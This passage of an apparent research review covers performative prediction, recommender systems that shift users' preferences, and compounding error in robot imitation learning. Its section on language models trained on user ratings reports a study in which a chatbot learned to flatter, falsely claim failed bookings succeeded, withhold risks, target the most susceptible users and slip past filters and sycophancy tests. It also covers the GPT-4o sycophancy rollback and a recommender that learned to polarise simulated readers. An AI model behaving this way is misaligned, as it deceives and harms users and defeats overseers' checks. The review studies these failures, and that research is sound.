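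Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a manager takes whichever the predictor rates higher. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a predictor that reports the true probabilities has an expected score of −0.69. If it instead reports 0.2 for the better action, the manager takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

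*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using at least two predictors and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. Steering the manager to a more predictable action then raises all the scores equally, so no predictor gains. Suppose the manager believes the more favourable report about each action. If one predictor understates the better action as before and the other reports honestly, the manager takes the better action, and the first predictor's expected score is 0.22 below the second's. If both understate it, either can gain 0.22 by reporting honestly instead.

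Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this arrangement, the manager takes the best action and all predictors report honestly on it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only these zero-sum rules have that property, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at one by accident. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the predictors reach an equilibrium. The list of actions must also be detailed. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor may still influence which dish the diner orders. The basic rule gives predictors little reason to be accurate about actions the manager doesn't take, but the manager can fix this by choosing among acceptable actions with some randomness.

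Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, training each model directly on the effect of its predictions on the user's choice. Without competition, the models predicted the chosen action well but became less accurate about the actions overall, and the benefit to the user soon stopped rising. With competition, both accuracy and benefit kept improving. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. It did this better when the same model's two predictions differed slightly than when they were identical, which is mild evidence that the method doesn't need predictors with exactly the same information.

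### Whether a predictor should steer

Hudson regards an incentive to influence outcomes as a defect, as do Oesterheld and colleagues. Much of the literature on performative prediction instead treats the lowest performative risk as the goal. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimal model typically more desirable than the stable one because it has the lowest performative risk, which Miller and colleagues describe as the loss that the deployer actually experiences. On this view, a bank that settles for the stable model accepts avoidable losses.

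The objection is that a predictable world isn't necessarily a good one. Hudson warns that a system rewarded for accuracy might push inflation, crime or health towards whatever levels are easiest to forecast, and notes that dead people are more predictable than living ones. A system could start behaving this way without anyone training it to, for instance through the population-based selection that Krueger and colleagues studied.

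Suppose the event in the constructed example is a loan default. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same loss, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer a 20% default rate to an 80% one. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and suggest adding a penalty for undesirable data, such as a high average default rate. Any such penalty, however small, would make 0 the best forecast. Retraining would still lead to 0.5, because each refit treats the default rate as fixed, and the penalty is then the same for every model.

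The two sides therefore disagree more about what the loss measures than about the mathematics. If the loss includes everything that matters to the people affected, lowering it by steering is good policy and refusing to steer leaves them worse off, but a loss that measures only forecasting error doesn't justify steering. Even with the penalty, a forecast of 0 is 20 percentage points too low and would mislead anyone who used it to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. It might be better to use one model to choose the lending policy and another to forecast accurately what happens under it.

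### Performative power

How much this dispute matters depends on how far a particular firm can steer people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure in *Performative Power* (2022). Take a population U and a set F of changes that the firm could make to its algorithm. For each person u, let z(u) be the data without the change and z_f(u) the data with change f. The firm's *performative power* is

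the maximum over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

For example, suppose a navigation service's most effective change would send 30 of every 100 drivers down a different road. If the distance is 1 for a changed road and 0 otherwise, the service's power over routes is 0.3. The number depends on which changes and which distance the investigator considers. It measures only how much people's behavior changes, not whether they are better or worse off.

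A firm with little power to steer people gains nothing from trying, compared with ordinary supervised learning on the data it observes. In a model of strategic classification, this power depends on how much people are willing to invest in changing their features. A monopoly can have a lot of power, but competition between just two firms can eliminate it if their services are perfect substitutes, because people can leave a firm that demands too much.

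An investigator can find a lower limit on the maximum effect without testing every possible change, since the maximum is at least as large as the effect of any one change. For search advertising, *Performative Power* gives a lower limit of 0.0048 clicks per impression, based on the effect of an advertisement's position. That is about five more clicks per thousand impressions, a 21% increase on the baseline of about 23.

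### Search results and school dropouts

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the power of search engines with an experiment on real users. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranges a participant's search results in the background, imitating a change to the search algorithm. Because the order is random, differences in clicks between arrangements show the causal effect of the arrangement. Past click records can't isolate this effect, because the results ranked most relevant appear at the top and people might have clicked on them anyway. The analysis covers tens of thousands of clicks. *Social Foundations of Computation* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) gives the extension's name as PowerMeter and identifies the case study as the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison-shopping service.

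The extension needs no cooperation from the search engine, which makes it useful to a regulator. However, it measures clicks, which are an immediate and minor response. In education, the outcome that matters may be years away and depends on what other people do with the prediction.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023 and scored pupils in grades 6 to 9 using more than 40 features. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that these included income and race. Twice a year, each school received a list that labelled every pupil green, yellow or red, for low, moderate or high risk of not graduating on time. The system was meant to change the outcomes it predicted by prompting schools to help pupils at risk.

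*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly a decade of data and models from the system for the first large-scale evaluation of its kind. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did. If a pupil with a red label graduates, the prediction may have been wrong, or the school may have helped, or both. The search experiment avoids this ambiguity by controlling the intervention.

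Few other datasets offer a clear measurement. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected self-induced shift, so they tested their detection method on artificial data and on real data with feedback added. For a set period, the method assigns predictions to cases by an arbitrary pattern, then reverses the pattern. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a particular prediction, the prediction is probably the cause. The method usually found strong feedback but sometimes missed weak feedback over short periods, and it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. Like the first stage of Miller and colleagues' algorithm, it requires issuing predictions that nobody believes, which would be hard to defend in a school or hospital.

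### Changing a population and learning about it

A successful intervention also makes later data harder to interpret. Rodemann and colleagues ask how far a model trained on people who have reacted to its predictions can be trusted elsewhere. In one of their examples, a job centre in Bavaria predicts who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time and sends them on training courses. If the courses work, they find jobs sooner, and the centre's new records describe a group that its predictions have changed. The German employment service then wants to know how well the model would perform nationwide, where people would also react to its predictions.

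In the worst case, the sample reacts in ways that make the predictions come true, while the population reacts in ways that make them false. The model then looks accurate on the sample, and retraining reinforces it. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error, assuming nothing about the reaction except that the data change continuously with the model. The limits depend on the sample size n and on the *response rate* m/n, where m is the number of people in the sample whose behaviour the predictions changed. If a navigation company tried a new model on 1,000 drivers in San Francisco and 200 of them changed route because of it, the response rate would be 20%. The company could use that figure as an estimate for the wider Bay Area.

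They illustrate the theory with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. As the employment service assigns more people to training, the guaranteed limit on the gap between the model's error in the sample and in the population grows. The service therefore has to choose between helping more people and keeping a tighter limit on that gap. This is a trade-off between guarantees, and the actual error may grow much less than the limit, since real samples and populations seldom react in exactly opposite ways. Retraining on the changed sample can tighten the guarantee, because the changes provide some information about how people respond.

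## Systems trained on the people they influence (2021–2026)

A news feed's designers train it on clicks, ratings and other signs of approval, all of which depend on what the reader likes. If the feed changes the reader's tastes, the same article gets a different score afterwards. The training target therefore changes with the system's behaviour, and the feedback used to judge the change in tastes comes from the reader whose tastes have changed. A bank, by contrast, can check a default forecast against its payment records, because whether a borrower missed a payment doesn't depend on what the borrower thinks of the bank.

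A learner that plans ahead can get more reward by changing the people it learns from. Suppose that changing a reader requires showing unpopular articles, which loses c clicks once but gains g clicks on every later recommendation. The change increases total clicks if more than c/g recommendations follow. Recommender systems traditionally optimized for immediate engagement, but developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement, and from 2021 several groups studied how such training would affect users.

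### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analysed the problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from a system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to its reward. The route designers want the system to use runs from a recommendation to the record of clicks and then to the reward. In another route, the recommendation changes the reader's opinions, which the system never observes, and those opinions change later clicks.

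The click record can't substitute for these opinions. In the paper's example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one because of an interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article on national politics.

The paper defines *user tampering* as learnable if influencing the reader's opinions would help the recommender earn more reward. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Every recommender changes its readers, but that alone does not count as exploiting user tampering.

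Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it on five readers, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each time a partisan reader sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule greatly simplifies a finding from studies of real social-media users that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

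The strongly left-wing reader initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. A recommender that always picks the left-wing source would get an average of 12 clicks from 30 articles. If, for illustration, each right-wing article multiplied the chance of a click on a left-wing one by 1.08, that chance would be about 0.74 after eight right-wing articles. Showing those eight first and then 22 left-wing articles would get an average of 0.8 + 22 × 0.74, or about 17 clicks.

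A Q-learning agent found this strategy. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, and in the second half left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. The rules did not allow the centrist reader to be polarised, and the agent matched that reader's tastes. The agent followed the same three phases with partisan readers who were not included in its training.

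For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a crude policy by hand. It recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has the most clicks per article. It earned similar rewards, and they conclude that training converged on tampering even though a safer policy was nearly as good. But about a third of the hand-written policy's random recommendations to a partisan reader come from the opposing side, so some of its reward may also have come from polarisation. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm will find such an incentive when it is built into simulated readers, but it can't show how strong the incentive is among real ones.

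### Measuring a shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a company could predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it, and train it to avoid those shifts. They represented each simulated user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle, and users value an item more the closer its direction is to their own. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences lie in either of two regions of the circle choose less randomly, which makes them more profitable to serve.

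The researchers trained one myopic recommender and one that used reinforcement learning. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the feed had been random. They also trained two more recommenders on the sum of all three scores, which penalises a shift away from the initial or random-feed preferences.

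| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engaged users, but the content they received had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. It had moved nearly the whole cohort towards one point on the circle. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift under reinforcement learning, but it reduced engagement by an amount the paper calls slight. Engagement was 30% lower than with unpenalised reinforcement learning, which a company might not consider slight, but only 8% lower than with the myopic recommender.

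These scores rely on the users' true preferences, which no company can observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 records of what users had been shown and what they chose, and used it to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained entirely in this simulation did almost as well on the true scores as one trained on the users themselves.

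The network was less reliable as a warning system. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised reinforcement learner's score by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. A company relying only on that estimate would have seen a modest benefit instead of a slight harm. The researchers also designed the environment so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and they warn that real settings may not have this property.

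### Language models trained on their users' ratings

With a chatbot, the feedback can be gamed within a single conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, the researchers collected the most positive and most negative ratings, and they trained the next version on those conversations. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

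- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. The model learned to give it, and no longer mentioned the consequences.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
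- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours emerged within a few rounds. The researchers did not expect every therapy user to reward bad advice, so they also ran versions in which only some users would. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave bad advice only to them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This policy earns the highest reward because each group gets answers it rates well. In these runs the background text described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report the same result without that wording.

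Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the examples. The researchers also had a stronger model filter out harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but in the booking chats the filter caught false claims of success, so the model learned to deceive by raising doubts about the trip instead, which was harder to detect. In the therapy and political chats, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

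Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training, including when 2% of users were susceptible. These tests use a different distribution of prompts, which lacks the cues that trigger the behaviour, just as recordings of good driving don't show the view from the edge of the road. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the model still gave harmful advice.

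Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. Their argument depends on the claim that a small minority of users who reward bad answers is enough, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. In that study, training on human feedback taught language models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. The stakes were lower, but the training selected for an effect on people, and the researchers measured it.

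### Evidence from deployed products

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI traced the problem to having focused too much on short-term feedback in training. The company later explained, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought before release that the model seemed slightly off, but users in comparison tests had responded well, and the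 company went ahead. Those tests relied on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the problem.

This is good evidence that training on users' approval can select for flattery in a real product. But it is a company's diagnosis after the fact, and several things had changed at once. It also doesn't measure how the flattery affected anyone's beliefs or decisions.

Experiments on social-media feeds measure effects on people directly. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Ranked feeds may still have influenced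 the participants before the study, and switching the ranking off might not have undone those effects.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that the order of posts in a feed can change people's attitudes within days. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, they reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X to show more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. This moved participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose the ordering themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a platform's training would favour an ordering because of its influence.

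Neither kind of evidence would prove exploitation in the sense of Kasirzadeh and Evans. That would require training the same recommender on people it can't influence and comparing the two policies, which is feasible only in a simulation.

### Three remedies

The penalty in the 2022 experiment needs a baseline for natural preference change, which is hard to define. Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal in which people could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers use a random feed instead. But a random feed also influences people. In their simulation it moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders, so part of the measured distance came from the baseline. Using users' initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem but treats every change as suspect, including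 changes users would have made on their own. With any baseline, the penalty would also apply to a tutor or therapist who changed someone's preferences as intended.

Another approach leaves the reward alone and removes the incentive along chosen causal routes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let Z_a be the condition of the delicate part after the system takes action a, and Z_0 its condition after some default action. Ordinary training and the *path-specific objective* then score the action differently:

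ordinary score = expected return given a and Z_a

path-specific score = expected return given a and Z_0

The system can still earn reward through all the other effects of action *a*. But it gets none for changing the delicate part, because the calculation uses the condition that part would have been in under the default.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on an errand. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into the river and take the short way. Under the path-specific objective, reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path after the push, so the short way earns nothing and the robot takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way, because it still responds to changes in the delicate part of the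 state (here, the person's position) but has no incentive to cause them.

They also tried the method on the simulated news site from the work on hidden incentives, treating users' interests, but not the mix of users, as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary population-based training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see.

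Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects seldom do harm. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise readers will still do so if the articles they find most interesting also happen to radicalise them. Stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample disproves it. The designer also has to calculate Z_0. Over more than one step, experiments cannot determine the required effects without further assumptions, so the method needs a simulator or an approximation.

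The simplest approximation is to freeze a model of the reader's preferences and train on the clicks it predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the frozen model goes out of date. A reader who independently develops an interest in politics would keep getting a feed chosen for someone indifferent to it.

Myopic training needs neither a baseline nor a simulator, but it prevents only some kinds of influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) identify three effects of shortening the planning horizon. First, it rules out influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows. Second, it leaves less time for the gains from influence to make up for the reward lost in achieving it. They prove for a broad class of cases that if influence raises the long-run average reward, it becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long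 enough. Third, a shorter horizon can encourage influence, because the system ignores any reward lost after the horizon. Clickbait, for example, raises today's clicks but erodes trust afterwards, so a myopic recommender will favour it when a far-sighted one may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A short horizon may give little protection. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on conversations of one or two turns, and a single flattering answer was enough to earn a high rating. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily and offer more personalisation. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help if flattery eventually disappoints people, but if flattery makes them more dependent or more easily pleased, it will be rewarded even more. Personalisation that draws on users' histories could also give a chatbot the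 kind of cue that the simulated chatbot used to recognise the 2% of simulated users it could manipulate.

### Whose preferences count

All of these remedies assume that someone can tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that no simple rule makes this distinction. They extended the Markov decision process by giving the person a reward function that can change, partly in response to the system. They then asked which version of the person should judge each step.

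In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. As his usual self, Bob rates each showing at −100. As a believer, he rates it at 100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to him either way, and that the system considers showing him conspiracy theories for three days. The total depends on the judge:

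| Who judges | Bob starts as usual | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 300 |
| Bob on the first day, ignoring later days | −100 | 100 |
| Bob as he would be without the system | −300 | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 |

Judging each day by Bob's preferences on that day respects his present wishes, and it is close to what a recommender does when it learns from clicks by reinforcement learning. But a system following this rule converts Bob to conspiracy theories if it has at least three days to make up for the reward it loses by doing so. Judging by the final Bob's preferences allows any successful manipulation, because the manipulated Bob always approves of it. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to the usual way of training language models on human feedback,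 in which people rate an answer after reading it.

Judging by Bob's initial preferences seems safer, but only if he starts in a condition worth preserving. If the system learns his preferences while he is a believer, it will keep him one and bring him back if he ever doubts. A system that ignores later days also fails when he starts as a believer.

Only the last rule rejects the conspiracy theories in both columns, but it fails on another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could persuade him to start, but he will hate living as a poet. Without the assistant he would have kept the ambition, so the rule evaluates his life by the preferences he had when he was ambitious. Under this rule, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though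 he then rates every day at −10.

One could appoint a particular Bob as the right judge, and most people would choose the one who doesn't believe in conspiracies, but they would base that choice on the story rather than the ratings. Suppose the system instead encourages exercise, which Bob dreads at first and later comes to value. The ratings could be exactly the same, yet many people would now side with the later Bob. A rule based only on the ratings must treat the two cases alike.

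This argument uses small examples against eight candidate rules, and it doesn't prove that a better rule is impossible. Carroll and colleagues note that people often help one another acceptably without any theory of changing preferences. The most cautious rule they propose lets the system act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the system doing nothing. A lesson that both the beginner and the later expert would value passes this test. For Bob, only leaving him alone passes, and in such cases they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system at all.

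## Imitation in robots with continuous actions (2025–2026)

A robot that imitates an expert has a fixed target, unlike a recommender, which may change the tastes it is trying to learn. But the guarantee for cloning with logarithmic loss relies on matching the expert's actions exactly. A clone can do this when the actions are moves in a board game or words in a sentence, but almost never when they are real numbers, such as the joint speeds of a robot arm.

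More data doesn't guarantee that a learner will match an expert's continuous actions exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this with a simple example. The expert's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1, and the learner sees the function's exact value at n random points. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case it never matches the expert exactly at a new point, however large n is. Engineers could make exact matches possible by rounding all actions to a grid, but the rounding would add a small error. With continuous actions, one therefore has to measure the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, and work out how much a small distance can grow.

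### Stable systems

In control theory, a system is *stable* if the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a very strong version. Take two runs of the same system, with states x_t and x′_t and control inputs u_t and u′_t. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, after any t steps,

‖x_(t+1) − x′_(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_k Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖

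where k runs from 1 to t. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a gap of 1 between the starting states shrinks to at most 0.35 after ten steps. If the inputs differ by 0.01 at every step, the runs never get more than 0.1 further apart, however long the episode lasts.

Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the system is stable both when left alone (*open loop*) and when the expert is correcting it (*closed loop*). They also assume that the expert is deterministic and that its actions change smoothly with the state. Even then, an imitator can make the system unstable by reacting to its own deviations. If the system were also stable under the imitator's control, the excess cost would be at most a constant times the *training error*, which is the distance between the imitator's and the expert's actions on the expert's states, summed over the episode.

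Their main theorem covers *simple* policies. These have an average action that varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness has the same distribution in every state. Deterministic neural networks with smooth outputs qualify, as do policies that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of stable problems in which some algorithm achieves a training error of order ε_n from n demonstrations, but every algorithm that returns a simple policy has, on at least one problem in the family, an expected excess cost of at least

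C₂ × min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²))

Here C₂ is a constant, L limits how fast the average action can change with the state, and M limits how fast that rate can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. In a version of the problem where ε_n = 1/n, each additional 100 steps therefore multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 130, until the loss reaches the cap.

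The theorem restricts only the finished policy, so it applies however the policy was trained. The same limit holds for offline reinforcement learning, even if it is given the costs, and for any method that infers the expert's goals from the demonstrations alone.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof starts from two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of numbers, the state is a pair (x, y), the controls are u and v, and the rules are:

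| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.75x + v |
| System 2 | −0.875x + 0.75y + u | v |

Both systems settle at zero without control input. In system 1, x would grow by half at every step on its own, but a positive x makes y negative, which then reduces x.

The demonstrations start with x = 0. Both experts respond with u = −0.75y and v = 0, which cancels the effect of y and keeps x at zero. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical and contain no example of how to respond when x isn't zero.

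Near zero, a smooth imitator that has learned this behaviour must act roughly as u = ax − 0.75y, for some number a that the data don't determine. Its second term removes the pull of y that kept system 1 stable. What remains is

next x = (1.5 + a)x in system 1, and (a − 0.875)x in system 2

The two multipliers are always 2.375 apart, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which makes them 1.1875 and −1.1875. Any error in x then grows by almost 19% per step in either system, or about a thousandfold in 40 steps. Copying the expert from the wrong system is worse, because it multiplies the size of the error by 2.375 at each step.

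The error enters x through a second set of demonstrations, which start in another part of the state space. There the expert has to compute a complicated function exactly to land on zero. The learner can only estimate this function from examples, so it misses by about ε_n in the x direction. Applying no control would be safe from then on, but the learner would fail to imitate the expert's response to y. Adding the same noise in every state doesn't help, because two runs that receive identical noise still move apart at the same rate.

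This argument holds only if the learner does not know the dynamics, because an engineer who knew which system the robot was in could choose a suitable value of a.

### Exceptions to the exponential bound

A policy can escape the bound by not being simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system in which the next state is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where ρ is now a known number above 1 but the learner doesn't know the sign. A smooth deterministic policy fails for one sign or the other. Three other kinds of policy can keep the error small:

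- A policy that depends on time can play −ρx at one step and ρx at the next. One of the two moves is right for the actual sign and brings the state to zero. A policy with memory can also work out the sign from the first step.
- A policy can toss a coin between −ρx and ρx at each step. Half the time this brings the state to zero, and otherwise it multiplies the error by 2ρ. With ρ = 1.5, an initial error of 0.001, and costs capped at 1, the expected cost per step peaks at about 0.011 after six steps and then falls.
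- A deterministic policy can switch abruptly between the two responses depending on how far the state is from zero. The error grows by a factor of at most (2ρ)² before it disappears.

Letting a policy's randomness vary with the state helps only to a limited extent. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of such policies whose average action changes smoothly with the state, a version of the cost that gives more weight to rare large failures still grows exponentially at first, then levels off at a value that shrinks more slowly than the training error as data accumulate.

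Better demonstrations also help. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region at every step after the first, and the training error is small enough, ordinary cloning with a smooth policy has an excess cost that grows in proportion to H for a given training error. This result requires the system to be stable only under the expert's control. Random noise during the demonstrations can produce this spread, so the result gives some theoretical support to noise injection. In the two-system example, noise would push x away from zero, and the expert's response would reveal the missing number.

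If the system may be unstable when left alone, choosing a different kind of policy does not prevent compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which every offline method, including those with memory or abrupt switching, has an excess cost of at least a constant times min(2^H ε_n, 1). An error of 0.001 can then grow to its maximum size in ten steps. The theorem requires more dimensions for longer episodes, at least 61 for an episode of 1,000 steps. The tricks above still work in one dimension.

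These are worst cases, and the constructed systems are unusual in that the one response the learner needs is hidden. Foster and colleagues' cloned policies showed almost no such growth on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

### Diffusion Policy and action chunks

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the construction behind their theorem to compare policies that engineers use. The expert always keeps one coordinate at zero, and a policy's error is the largest value that coordinate reaches. Ordinary cloning used a neural network trained on squared error. The main alternative was *Diffusion Policy*, which generates an action by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages, guided by the current observation. Engineers usually choose it because it can represent several ways of doing a task.

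They also tested *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and the robot carries them all out before observing again. The cloned network's error compounded strongly. Diffusion Policy did better than the cloned network with one action at a time, and better still with chunks of four and eight actions, which avoided exponential growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to open-loop stability: the robot doesn't react to its own deviations during a chunk, so the system can damp them.

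Two other results show how misleading the training error can be here. Performance in deployment worsened during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random controls started with larger errors but eventually outperformed every learned policy, because their errors did not accumulate.

Chunking was already standard in robotics by then. Two 2023 methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, had made it popular, and nearly every large robot policy since has used it, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). But a robot that acts for up to a second without using new observations can't correct a slipping grip during that time, so it matters whether chunking itself is necessary.

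### Delayed policies

A common explanation is that chunking shortens the effective horizon. A robot that decides once every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Lazzati and colleagues tested this explanation using a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so it doesn't shorten the horizon.

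Their theory gives chunking and delay the same bound. Suppose a deviation in the state carries over to the next state without growing, and the policy's response to it can add another of the same size. A policy that responds to the current state can then double the deviation at every step, which multiplies it by 1,024 in ten steps. During a ten-step chunk, every response depends on the deviation at the start, so each step adds at most that amount and the total grows by a factor of at most 11. A ten-step delay has the same effect because the robot always responds to an older and usually smaller deviation.

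For a prediction error of ε, the ordinary policy's loss is therefore of order 2^H ε in the worst case, while the loss with chunks or delays of k steps is at most of order (k+1)^(H/k) ε. At H = 20 and k = 10, 2^H is about a million and (k+1)^(H/k) is 121. The improved bound requires the policy to predict the expert's actions accurately k steps ahead, and it is still exponential in H for any fixed k. Lazzati and colleagues get much slower growth when each action is a target position that the robot reaches almost immediately, with rates of H² for ordinary policies and H²/k for policies with chunks or delays.

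They then trained diffusion policies on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Libero and Robomimic. The policies learned to predict 20 actions at a time, so the same trained network could run in different ways. This table gives success rates in percent, with the best chunk length or delay for the chunked and delayed policies:

| Tasks | Latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
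|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

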